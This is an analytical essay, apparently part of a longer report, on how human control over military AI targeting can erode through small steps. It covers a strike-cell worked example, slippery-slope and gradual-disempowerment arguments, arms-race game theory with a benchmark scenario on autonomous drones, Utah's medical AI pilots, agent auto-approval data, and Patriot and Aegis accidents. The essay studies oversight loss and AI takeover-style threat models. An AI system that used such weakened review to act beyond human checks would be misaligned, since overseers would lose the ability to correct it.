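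A series of defensible choices can also end badly without circular preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. An officer might see careful review and rapid attack this way, because careful review protects farmers and rapid attack protects the town. Suppose the cell switches from careful review to rapid attack, and another unit takes the second drone, which the cell had used for checking. After a bad night, the cell returns to careful review without that drone. Both switches were defensible, but the cell's careful review is now worse than it was at the start.

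### Whether the steps compound

A hypothetical cell makes 20 decisions a day. Five per cent of the machine's proposals are wrong, or one a day, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, so on average one error gets past them every five days. The cell then takes ten steps. Each step raises the number of decisions by 30 per cent. It also lowers the share of errors the reviewers catch by a tenth of its previous value, because they are busier and see less for themselves.

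| | Start | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 20 | 26 | 74 | 276 |
| Share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch | 80% | 72% | 47% | 28% |
| Missed errors a day if the machine does not improve | 0.2 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| Missed errors a day if the machine's error rate falls by a quarter at each step | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the machine does not improve, the first step adds about one missed error every six days. By the end, the cell misses almost ten a day. The two changes make each other worse because more proposals pass through a weaker check. Alone, they would add 2.6 and 0.5 missed errors a day, but together they add 9.7. The tenth step adds about 16 times as many missed errors as the first, although both change the cell by the same percentages.

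These figures are invented, and they leave out the machine's progress. Later versions of software are usually better, so the bottom row of the table assumes that the machine's error rate falls by a quarter at each step. It ends at about 0.28 per cent, and the cell misses 0.56 errors a day. That is nearly three times as many as at the start, but there are almost 14 times as many decisions, so the risk that any one decision is a missed error falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 490.

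Whether the cell has become safer depends on whether safety is measured by the error rate or the total number of errors. A commander who would have needed those 276 decisions anyway can point to the lower rate, while a family living beside the road has reason to care about the total. To keep the total at 0.2 a day, the machine's error rate would have to fall by almost a third at each step. Improvements in the machine can offset weaker review only if they come fast enough, and nothing about the individual steps guarantees that.

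After ten steps, the reviewers catch 28 per cent of wrong proposals whether or not the machine improves. Losing control is therefore different from losing safety. A cell can lose most of its control while its results get better, so better results do not show that people are still in control.

Control matters even when the machine does well, because conditions change. At harvest time, lorries loaded with irrigation pipes might fill the valley road and push the machine's error rate back up to 5 per cent. The cell, which had been missing about one error every two days, would then miss ten a day. With its original catch rate of 80 per cent, it would miss fewer than three. Good review protects against such changes, but after a quiet year a cell may notice only the effort it takes.

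To have control, a commander needs to be able to change the result when the software fails or when a ceasefire makes yesterday's target the wrong one. Some people would say that a commander has control if the right lorries get hit, so more accurate software gives the commander more control. This is partly right, since few commanders want to direct every movement for its own sake, but it makes control depend on the software continuing to do what the commander wants.

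Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when people's engagement weakens, not every time autonomy increases. They think a force can automate more and still be safe if it requires people to review the system's work at fixed points. They would adjust autonomy to each mission, with more human involvement when the stakes are higher. The arms company Lockheed Martin has talked of "dialable autonomy", in which an operator can turn a machine's autonomy up or down. Steps toward autonomy would not have to compound if people really did turn it down.

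But the safeguards use up the time that automation was supposed to save. Annett and Giordano expect that forces will be tempted to skip continuous testing when operations are moving fast. They also warn that a force may judge its attacks with the same data systems that recommended them. If the strike cell's software examines film of the wreckage and classifies burnt irrigation pipes as rocket tubes, it will record a mistake as a success. The cell could then believe it was in the bottom row of the table when it was in the row above.

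### Whether people compare each step only with the last

Armed forces keep records, hold inspections and rewrite their rules, so they could compare today's arrangement with the original one. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) recommends revising the Pentagon's directive every two to three years. A fixed timetable would at least give someone the job of looking back, but it would help less if each review started from the previous version of the rules. Officers only a year into their posts may never have seen the original arrangement.

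Small changes are also hard to measure. In the example, the first step lowers the catch rate from 80 to 72 per cent. To detect that drop by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real change), the cell would need about 450 wrong proposals from before the step and 450 from after it. At little more than one a day, collecting them would take over two years unless trainers planted mistakes. Like the self-torturer, the cell cannot tell one setting from the next, though it could easily tell the first from the last, because about 15 wrong proposals from each would be enough to distinguish 80 per cent from 28. An officer who asks only whether the latest change did harm will usually find no evidence that it did.

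*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), an article on how one law can lead to another, suggests why people let small changes pass. They have little time and spend it on big questions, tend to leave small ones to experts, and do not want to seem petty or extreme. Journalists also prefer covering something new to covering the sixth or seventh step in a series. In the strike cell, an analyst who objected to shortening the countdown from twenty seconds to eighteen would probably look difficult, and colleagues would reasonably ask what harm two seconds could do.

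Volokh offers these as ideas about voters, legislators and judges, illustrates them with hypothetical cases, and calls for empirical research. He also acknowledges that people may sometimes resist a series of small changes more strongly than one large one. An army differs from an electorate in ways that could help or hurt. It can order an inspection, but it also teaches junior members to accept their superiors' decisions. People plausibly judge each step against the last, but Volokh's article does not establish how often.

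People who remember the starting point may still keep going, because remembering it helps them keep control only while they can go back. Quinn's self-torturer can try every setting each week before the dial returns to its current one. At 600, he knows how much better 0 feels, but he can only stay there or move to 601 for another $10,000. An officer who remembers the original arrangement likewise cannot return to it if the experienced analysts have left and the money for the second drone is gone.

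The starting point may also be the wrong standard. If the enemy has learned to fire and drive away within three minutes, a cell that still takes ten will never hit a launcher, and there is little point in comparing every change with the old routine. White's proposal avoids this problem because it does not treat the starting point as ideal. The officers would ask what limits a sensible planner would have set at the beginning, knowing that pressure for speed would grow. Those limits might allow some loss of review time but not the loss of all independent video.

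Judging each step against the last is a more serious problem if people's idea of "enough" control also shifts. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) argues that the way armed forces use autonomous weapons can change international norms, meaning shared standards of appropriate behaviour. Their book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022) separates fundamental norms, which concern what is lawful or morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well inside an organisation. Engineers and crews settle on a routine because it is efficient. The routine spreads, other forces feel pressure to copy it, and eventually people regard it as a proper way to use force. Bode and Huelss call this silent norm-making because it happens as people design, test, train with and operate weapons, without a debate or a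 treaty.

Their main case is air defence, where they argue that decades of routine have made a weak form of human control seem acceptable. In the strike cell, the same process might begin when a crew uses a twenty-second countdown during one bad month. The next crew learns the countdown in training. Ten years later, a diplomat who has to say what human control means describes a person watching a twenty-second countdown, because the army does this and nobody at home objects.

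A good reason for doubt is that governments have become much more explicit about human control. Diplomats discuss it every year, so it is hard to call the norm silent. In a 2025 paper for HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, Bode herself calls the need for enough human control over the use of force a recognised governance principle. She also says in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that many states are now keen to spell out what human control requires.

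Bode and Huelss can reply that a principle may gain support while its content weakens, since governments that endorse human control still disagree about what it requires. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, argues that existing weapons have already shaped how states think about the subject, although public debate treats autonomous weapons as a future problem. This would explain why a state might define human control so that all its weapons meet the definition, but so would self-interest. Bode and Huelss observe that states and companies choose definitions of autonomy that suit them. Better evidence for silent norm-making would be a state that accepted a weaker standard despite having no such weapons to protect, or officers who sincerely believed that their routine had always counted as full control.

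### Which kind of slope the argument needs

People use "slippery slope" for all these patterns, but the military argument does not depend on the sorites paradox, which would show only that "enough control" is a vague term. The self-torturer is more relevant because his case shows how a series of choices can be a mistake even if each choice looks right. However, his case gives no reason to expect that anyone will take the next step. Predicting that requires a causal explanation of how taking one step makes another more likely.

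Volokh defines a slippery slope causally, as a case where one decision, which a person may find attractive, substantially raises the chance that others will later make another decision, which that person opposes. In his example, a city considers putting cameras on its street lamps. Twenty per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it. But 30 per cent of the people in the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42 per cent and fails, while a proposal for cameras alone gets 56 per cent and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and a proposal to add face recognition passes with 60 per cent. The voters who wanted cameras without face recognition have helped to bring about the outcome they most opposed, even though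 nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

Weapons can follow the same pattern. An army that wants human-supervised AI has to buy sensors, data links and launchers that accept orders from a computer. After that, moving to a countdown may take only a software update. A defence minister who would have refused to pay for a stage 3 system might agree to the update because it is cheap, even if their view of autonomous weapons hasn't changed.

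Volokh also answers the common reply that if people can stop now, they will be able to stop later. Different people, with different preferences, may make the later decision. An officer who accepts the first change can't assume that a successor will draw the line between approval and a countdown, even though that line is logically easy to draw.

A slippery-slope argument is fallacious when it assumes that two things don't differ because there is no sharp line between them, or that a later step is certain because an earlier one has happened. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), a law review article on the structure of such arguments, claims only that accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept the next, though not certain or even very likely to. A warning that labelling lorries will lead to killer robots is weak without an explanation of how one would lead to the other.

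Even if each step helps cause the next, the process may stop before full autonomy. Suppose the first of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of being taken, and each later step has a 90 per cent chance of following the one before. The chance of taking all ten is then about 35 per cent, but the average number taken is nearly six. In the worked example without better software, five steps are enough to raise missed errors tenfold. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that human control may shrink a great deal than the claim that armed forces will end up with full autonomy.

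Fear of later steps can also lead people to reject a good proposal, which Volokh calls "slippery slope inefficiency". Software that flags contradictions between sensors might have prevented the strike that wounded two of Ramos's Rangers, and an army that refused it for fear of autonomous weapons would lose that benefit. Volokh's remedy is a firm limit on the later step, so that people can accept the earlier one with less fear. He also points out that a slippery slope can run in both directions. A rule that requires slow approval of every attack may be so unpopular with troops under fire that they ignore it, and then get used to ignoring rules.

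### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies the argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more and more of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Votes and property rights might remain but lose much of their effect. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner.

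The steps look much like those in the strike cell. A company that replaces its analysts with software saves money, and its competitors have to follow. A ministry that lets AI draft its rules works faster. Kulveit and colleagues think such changes reinforce each other across society, since companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They also think making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because every owner could have good reasons to delegate more even if they all disliked the overall result.

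Some critics doubt that people with obedient AI systems would let this happen. Each person could have an AI adviser that noticed the loss of influence early, explained it and helped to organise a response. Pensioners and shareholders already live on income from other people's work, and they have not lost their political power. A defender of the theory can answer that pensioners still vote in states that need millions of other people to cooperate, and that good advice does not help much when each person would lose too much by acting on it alone. Critics have the better case if governments act early, while they still depend on human workers and taxpayers.

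Other critics expect power to pass to a small group of people who own or command the AI systems. Most people would still lose control, but to others who wanted it rather than through a shift that nobody chose. Both can also happen, if a series of unplanned steps creates an opportunity that somebody later uses to take power.

The theory is much harder to test than the claim about a strike cell. Nobody can plant known mistakes in a society and count how many its citizens catch, and influence over an economy has no natural unit. The theory also covers so many kinds of change that almost any new use of AI could seem to support it. But it includes a form of control that the worked example leaves out. Soldiers can refuse an order, so a government that relies on them has to keep enough of them willing to obey. If software replaced the analysts, operators and officers in every strike cell, the government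 would no longer need their consent, even if the software hit fewer farm lorries than they did.

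## Why each step is taken, and whether it can be taken back

Armed forces take most steps towards autonomy to solve practical problems, such as too much video to watch or a radio link that keeps failing. Each problem mainly gives a reason to cross one boundary between the stages, so a force can have a strong reason to take one step and hardly any to take the next.

### Four practical pressures

Armed forces enter stage 1 because they have too much data. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Pentagon's intelligence staff had more drone video than they could review by hand, and Maven took over that work after its launch in 2017. Three drones filming around the clock produce 72 hours of video a day, which would take nine analysts on eight-hour shifts to watch once. Without software, most of the video goes unwatched, so this step is the easiest to defend. However, software that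 searches all 72 hours will also find more lorries than the analysts did, leaving the officer with too many targets to examine.

The need for speed drives the move from stage 2 to stage 3, because human approval takes time and some attacks come too fast for it. In 2024, Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision (The Washington Times, 2024). He promised that someone who understood the technology's limits would always take responsibility for deploying it. That would move human control from the moment of the attack to the earlier decision to deploy.

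Some of the haste is a choice. A ship's crew with a missile seconds away cannot take more time, but the strike cell often can, since a parked lorry may still be there in five minutes. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration*, a student essay, argues that once software presents its recommendations with high confidence, disagreement can look reckless and delay incompetent. Speed also weakens control before a force reaches the boundary. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI projects for the US Army, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that shorter decision cycles leave commanders less time to understand the software's logic, and he thinks inexperienced leaders may defer to the software more.

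The risk of losing the radio link is a reason to move from stage 3 to stage 4. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this the strongest operational case for removing people, though it adds that the same conditions remove the last chance to stop a mistake. Suppose the strike cell sends out twenty drones and the enemy jams twelve. If jammed drones hold fire, the enemy has prevented 60 per cent of the attacks without shooting anything down, and has good reason to buy more jammers. If jammed drones keep attacking, nobody can cancel those twelve attacks. As a compromise, the cell could let a jammed drone finish an attack only on a lorry that the officer had already selected, but the drone could not then attack a launcher that arrived after the link failed.

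Staff shortages and costs create the most pressure at the step from stage 2 to stage 3, because stage 2 requires a person to approve every attack. Suppose the software proposes sixty targets an hour, day and night, and a proper check takes three minutes. Stage 2 then needs three operators on duty at all times, or about thirteen people working forty-hour weeks. At stage 3, one operator at a time can watch all the countdowns, which takes five people. The cell saves eight salaries, and its manual still gives the operator the power to cancel. But one operator can check only twenty targets an hour, so the other forty attacks go ahead unexamined, and for those the cell is in practice at stage 4.

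### Fear that a rival will move first

Fear of a rival puts pressure on every boundary, because wherever a force decides to stop, its rival may already have gone further. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, sent its senior leaders a memo setting out a new AI strategy. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth, who called military AI a race in the memo and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI system does what people intend.

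*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, illustrates the reasoning with an invented case. The defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with its main rival over drones that can kill without human confirmation. Each side must either limit the drones or accelerate, without knowing what the other will do. If both limit them, they keep rough military parity and run less risk of accidental escalation. If only one accelerates, it gains a decisive edge in the air. If both accelerate, they pay for an arms race and constantly risk misfires. The table ranks these outcomes for the minister's state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and adds a second game in which accelerating alone is less attractive than mutual limits.

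| Outcome for the minister's state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 3 | 4 |
| It accelerates, the rival limits | 4 | 3 |
| Both accelerate | 2 | 2 |
| It limits, the rival accelerates | 1 | 1 |

The minister's case is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival limits its drones, the minister's state gets a payoff of 4 by accelerating and 3 by limiting. If the rival accelerates, the state gets 2 by accelerating and 1 by limiting. Accelerating is better either way, and the rival can reason the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Only mutual acceleration is stable, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines as neither side being able to gain by changing its own choice alone. When the researchers put the minister's choice to two AI models, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit drones.

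In a trust dilemma, mutual limits are stable too, because a state that breaks them drops from 4 to 3. Each side wants to limit if the other does, and accelerates only if it fears the other won't. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. The worse it is to be the only one that limits, the more trust a state needs. If p is the chance that the rival limits, limiting is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and accelerating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so limiting is better when p is above one half. If limiting alone were worth −2 instead of 1, p would have to be above 0.8.

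Weapons could fit either game, depending on what a state gains by removing the person. The gain is large against incoming missiles, but against parked lorries it may be a few minutes per attack, with more mistakes and a greater chance of starting an unwanted fight. A government that treats every step as part of one race may therefore give up control where its rival would gain little by doing the same.

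Even in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can be stable if the states face the choice again every year and can catch each other cheating. Suppose each state will accelerate permanently once it discovers that the other has accelerated. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival finds out and 2 a year afterwards, compared with 3 a year if both stay restrained. If discovery takes one year, a state gains nothing by cheating if it values next year at least half as much as this one. If discovery takes four years, it must value each year at least 84 per cent as much as the year before for the same to be true.

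Detecting breaches is the hard part of an agreement on the stages of control. A satellite can count launchers, but it cannot show whether their software waits for approval or starts a countdown. *The Manhattan Trap* explains that verification works by making a breach visible, not by changing the payoffs. It also draws on work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections open enough to prove compliance may reveal secrets that a state needs for its security. An inspector who could read the strike cell's targeting software would also learn how to hide a lorry from it. Small steps add to the problem because each is hard to detect and seems too minor to justify ending an agreement.

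A state that is ahead can also restrain itself alone for a while. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a race between two countries to build more capable AI rather than weapons. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race at full speed. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to work on safety, and to 27 per cent if both pause. After 12 months the follower overtakes a leader that has paused alone. A mutual pause can continue, and at 24 months it cuts the risk to 7 per cent. That result assumes that the danger ends for everyone once the first country has come through it. If each country has to come through its own dangerous period, the 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent. The numbers depend on the model, but the limit on one-sided restraint is more general. An army with better missiles and sensors than its enemy can keep requiring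 a person to approve each attack, but only while its lead lasts.

### Why steps are hard to reverse

A technician might need an hour to turn the strike cell's countdown back into an "approve" button, but the people who used to press it are harder to replace. If the cell has gone from thirteen operators to five, it has to find and train eight more, and may no longer employ anyone who can teach them to recognise a launcher without a label. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warns of the same loss in medicine, citing research that heavy reliance on AI can erode professionals' skills.

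Procurement and doctrine also make these steps harder to reverse. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that weapons programmes gain supporters, units come to depend on systems already in the field, and doctrine adapts to what the equipment can do. It concludes that Congress will find it easier to require human control before armed forces receive these systems than afterwards. Some of these commitments are long. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* reports that the US Army awarded the software company Salesforce a ten-year, $5.6 billion contract for AI-enabled systems.

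The volume of work may be the hardest obstacle. In the worked example of ten steps, the cell's decisions rose from 20 a day to 276. At three minutes each, properly checking every decision took one hour a day at the start and would take almost fourteen by the end. By then other units would have planned their movements assuming the cell could attack that many targets. A commander who restored full checks without more staff would have to tell those units that most of the attacks were cancelled.

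### When people have gone back

People sometimes reverse a step. The judges in Kentucky who returned to their earlier habits after trying a risk-assessment tool still had the authority to decide without it, and still knew how. The designers of the Tomahawk display dropped its recommendations after an experiment, before any crew depended on them. The US Army changed its Patriot procedures after batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The dead were allied airmen, so their own side had a strong reason to investigate. Armies have such a reason less often when the victims are farmers behind enemy lines.

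Lost skills can also come back. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, when satellites seemed to make the skill unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in the 2010s, partly because it feared an enemy would jam the signals. The Navy kept using satellites, so the recovered skill serves as a backup.

In a more recent example, Utah lets companies test AI in ways that its ordinary rules would forbid, and one of them, Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that it had learned of the partnership only once the system was live, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state declined, as KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports. In its reply, *Medical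 Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

Utah has tightened its terms for Doctronic. Originally the company could apply to move beyond full review after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250, and two drugs are no longer on the list. These changes were easy to make because physicians were still reviewing prescriptions. If Doctronic had already moved them to other work, it would have had to hire replacements.

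These cases are too few and too varied to show how often armed forces reverse a step. The record is also biased, because an army that changes its practice after an accident leaves documents, while one that keeps a bad routine may leave none. The premise is more convincing if it is modified: people can reverse a step fairly easily while the old way of working survives, but it becomes increasingly difficult afterwards.

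### The case for handing over gradually

Hospitals let junior surgeons operate under supervision before they operate alone, and few people would call this a slippery slope. On this view, a careful institution extends trust gradually, testing each step while it can still go back. This avoids both banning a useful system and trusting it all at once. Critics of small steps need to say what they would prefer, since large steps are riskier and taking none means giving up the benefits.

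Another of Utah's pilots follows this pattern. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began offering AI-issued prescriptions for acne at $4.99 a month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three phases: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for about the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments and cannot treat severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

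The pilot starts at stage 2, since no patient gets a prescription without approval. The next phase is closer to stage 3, even though doctors review prescriptions after patients get them. A skin cream works slowly, so a doctor who spots a mistake the next day can usually stop the treatment before it does much harm. Once doctors check only a sample, the AI is at stage 4 for the prescriptions they skip, unless a patient complains or a weekly check-in reveals a problem.

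However much time has passed, the state lets Nolla advance only if its AI agrees with physicians in at least 95 per cent of cases and misses no "hard stops", the rules that block patients such as minors and pregnant women. A hundred cases are enough to catch a clearly bad system. If the true agreement rate were 90 per cent, the AI would have only about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 in a hundred. But a hundred cases can't rule out rare errors. Even if every case should trigger a hard stop, a system that missed 3 per cent of them would have about a one in twenty chance of missing none.

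Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to a human physician for review. The agreement lasts twelve months, and all parties must sign any change to the plan. Applied to the agreement as a whole, the silence test shows that if nobody does anything, the permission expires and the old rule returns, whereas in the strike cell the countdown stays.

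The requirements can also keep a company from moving to the next phase. Seven months after its partnership with Utah began, Doctronic was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its AI had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. That agreement rate would have been too low for a third company, Legion Health, which needs more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's slow progress may also be due to how few prescriptions it had handled.

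The pilots have weaknesses, however. The AI can agree with physicians and still be wrong. Public Citizen fears that physicians' supervision will become a rubber stamp, and a physician who sees the AI's answer first may agree partly out of automation bias. Published accounts of Nolla's terms differ. According to the state, two physicians approve each early prescription, and a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent is reviewed in the final stage. Press reports describe one physician and a weekly sample.

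Even if each extension of medical AI passes its own test, the share of medical decisions that no doctor sees could keep growing. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. Doctronic's physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. Somebody still has to compare the combined effect of these changes with the starting point, and Utah has at least tasked its office with reporting to the legislature every year.

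### How users of AI agents extend trust

Users can give an AI agent more freedom without signing a formal agreement. In 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its AI, including Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work with fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

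Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The experienced users have moved from stage 2 to stage 3 but still use the override, a better outcome than the argument about small steps would predict. However, manual approval was the default, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to their taste, as Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reprinted in The Greek Courier). People who distrusted the agent may also have given up before their 750th session, and a count of interruptions does not show how many mistakes users missed.

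Human oversight was also less common in complex tasks, though a careful institution would probably oversee those more closely. When developers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87 per cent of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent in complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking of Claude Code's actions the default for many users. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. If the check blocks the agent repeatedly, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic therefore had a measured comparison and a way to return to human approval, which most users who change their own settings lack. But testers who had already seen fifty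 or more requests caught only about 5 per cent, so the check was compared with human review that constant requests had already weakened. New users also now start by giving the agent more autonomy than most earlier users chose to give it after hundreds of sessions.

### Telling a tested handover from drift

A tested handover has a stated baseline, a criterion for advancing, a measured error rate and a trigger for going back. Drift can consist of the same changes made without these safeguards. Suppose the strike cell wants to replace approval with a countdown. It would first plant mistakes among the proposals and measure how many its reviewers catch, say 80 per cent. It would adopt the countdown only if the operator still caught at least 75 per cent, keep planting mistakes every week, and restore approval if the share fell below 70 per cent. Later changes would have to meet the same 75 per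 cent threshold, so that small losses could not add up to a large one.

The baseline should be based on human review that works, or the cell will repeat the problem with the tired testers. If its operators have already lost their raw video and are catching only 30 per cent of mistakes, a countdown that keeps the rate at 30 per cent would pass a test against that baseline without making anyone safer.

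Some of this can be done in wartime. Trainers can plant mistakes in exercises, so a force can establish a baseline before it changes anything. The force can also write down a criterion for advancing, though its superiors may care more about adoption. In his memo, Hegseth told commanders to treat adoption rates as a decisive variable, and Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by how fast forces adopt technology, not by how reliable it is. A cell that refused to advance because it had failed its own test would lower the adoption rate.

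The error rate is much harder to measure. An acne patient whose skin gets worse can report it at the next weekly check-in, but a farmer whose lorry the cell destroyed may be dead or on the other side of the front, and the only evidence may be a few seconds of film. Exercises have known answers but include only the conditions the trainers thought of. The enemy will also change how it hides launchers once it learns what the software looks for, so an error rate measured in spring may be wrong by summer.

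Going back is also more dangerous in war. If Utah returns a pilot to full review, some patients wait longer for a cream. If the strike cell restores approval during a bombardment, launchers may escape and go on shelling the town, so the cell's commander has a strong reason to ignore the trigger when it applies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is more reluctant to test AI where a mistake could do serious damage or would be hard to correct. By that standard, attacks on people would be the last use to test, because a commander can undo a change in settings but not the attacks made under it.

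The cell would face less danger if it restored approval during a lull, when launches are rare and losing a few minutes matters less. It could then keep approval when the shelling resumed, as long as it still had thirteen people who could tell rocket tubes from irrigation pipes.

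## How control has shifted in air defence, targeting and drone warfare

Air defence crews have moved back and forth between the stages of human control for more than forty years. Their accidents are better documented than most attacks on ground targets, because the victims were often allies or airline passengers whose governments demanded an explanation.

### Phalanx and Aegis

In the 1970s, navies feared that missiles flying low over the sea would arrive before a crew could react. One American answer was Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has been a warship's last line of defence since 1980. Its crew can operate it manually or let it detect, track and fire automatically. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air defence systems and finds that several short-range ones take about six seconds between detecting a target and engaging it. A missile flying at 300 metres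 a second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time.

In automatic mode, such a gun is at stage 3 on paper, but six seconds is rarely long enough for the crew to check the radar, so in practice most individual shots are at stage 4. The crew exercises effective control by deciding when to switch the mode on. An essay in War on the Rocks cites ship self-defence as a case where keeping a human in the loop can work less well than leaving one out. Phalanx is a poor example of small steps adding up, because navies bought such guns to respond faster than any crew could.

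Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, can also engage targets automatically in some circumstances, but in its best-known accident a captain made the decision to fire. In May 1987, Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark, whose captain had tracked the attacking aircraft and held fire. The US then gave its captains in the Persian Gulf more freedom to shoot first. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off nearby. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10.47, and at 10.51 the captain decided to fire. All 290 people on board the airliner died.

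The crew had told the captain that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's instruments showed its altitude correctly. Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number, which the captain did not notice, and the old number now belonged to an American aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. A nearby frigate without Aegis, the USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain thought the airliner was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

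The Vincennes was at stage 1. Its captain formally had full control, but he had only four minutes to act, during a gun battle and on false information. Bode and Watts see this as a case of too little trust in the machine, because the crew disregarded a correct reading. The looser rules on shooting first also made the attack more likely, and the silence test would not have detected that change.

### The Patriot's two modes

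The US Army introduced Patriot, a land-based missile system, in January 1984. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes what happened to its operators. In semi-automatic mode (stage 2), Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (stage 3), it fires unless an operator halts it.

Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nothing friendly was likely to be flying. In a nuclear war, the Army would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot was given the mode because Safeguard's software was available and might be useful in a war with the Soviet Union. But Patriot operates lower in the sky, where many kinds of aircraft mix with missiles. Early studies found the mode's logic unreliable in unusual or ambiguous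 situations, and the Army first instructed crews not to use it.

Upgrades that began in 1988 let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each interception. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report later put its overall success rate below 9 per cent. Much of the Army's confidence in the automatic mode had therefore come from results that were probably wrong, and the Army paid little attention to reports that Patriot had nearly shot down friendly aircraft.

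After the war, the Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the consequences and urged the designers of the system and its training to be careful with the automatic mode, but he did not persuade them. Twelve years later, an officer investigating Patriot's accidents told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

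### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in late March 2003, a Patriot battery detected an object that its computer classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and would have threatened the battery itself. The object was a British Tornado jet, and the Patriot's missile killed both crew members.

A British inquiry found several causes. Patriot's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery was operating alone, and the aircraft did not reply to its signal asking for identification. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the lieutenant who made the decision was 22 and had just finished training. Bode and Watts cite the inquiry's finding that crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

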